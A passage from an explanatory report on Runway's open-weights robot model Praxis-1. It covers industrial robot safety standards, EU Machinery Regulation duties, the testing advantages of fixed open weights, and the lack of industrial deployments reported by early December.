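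ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot's manufacturer and another for the company that installs it. The 2025 revision added guidance from a separate document on robots that work close to people, including limits on how hard a robot may press or strike a person. The standard suits an arm like the RO1 better than a humanoid like Moby, which may fall if it loses power. ISO has been working on a separate standard for industrial robots that have to balance.

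The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, makes the manufacturer responsible for assessing the risks of the finished machine, including its control software. A factory that changes a machine after buying it can take on the same duties if the manufacturer didn't plan for the change and it creates a new danger requiring extra protection. Replacing a robot's original program with a fine-tuned version of Praxis-1 could count as such a change. The regulation also requires an outside assessment for certain safety components that use machine learning and keep changing their behaviour. A builder who leaves the emergency stop and speed limits to conventional electronics would probably avoid that requirement.

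Open weights also have safety advantages. A factory can run thousands of tests on the exact version it plans to use, such as covering a camera or putting a mannequin in the robot's path. It can then keep that version unchanged for years. With a cloud service, the provider may update the model overnight, and last month's tests may no longer apply. Independent researchers can also look for faults without asking Runway for access.

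Being able to "inspect" the model will probably help a factory less than the word suggests, however. Nobody can tell from reading 27 billion weights what a robot will do when a child walks up to it. In practice, inspection means testing. A large manufacturer can pay for that, but a small workshop that downloads the model may not, and Runway may not know that the workshop exists.

### Use by early December

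The first organisations to adopt Praxis-1 were software makers. Hugging Face, vLLM, NVIDIA and Reactor all supported it at release, which suggests that Runway arranged this in advance. Their support makes the model easier to try but is only weak evidence of demand from robot makers.

There is much less evidence of work in factories and warehouses. On 22 November, Le Fil Robotique reported that no one had announced an industrial deployment and that the partners had not published figures from any pilot projects. Its earlier report on the release described the plank test as a trial and noted that Runway had given no prices or dates for commercial use.

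Few robotics projects could reach deployment in less than four weeks, so the lack of deployments by early December is no sign of failure. Le Fil Robotique expects the first useful evidence to come from independent tests on real robots, or from a pilot at Noble Machines or Standard Bots. Runway says it is working on longer-term reasoning, planning and models that can improve themselves.
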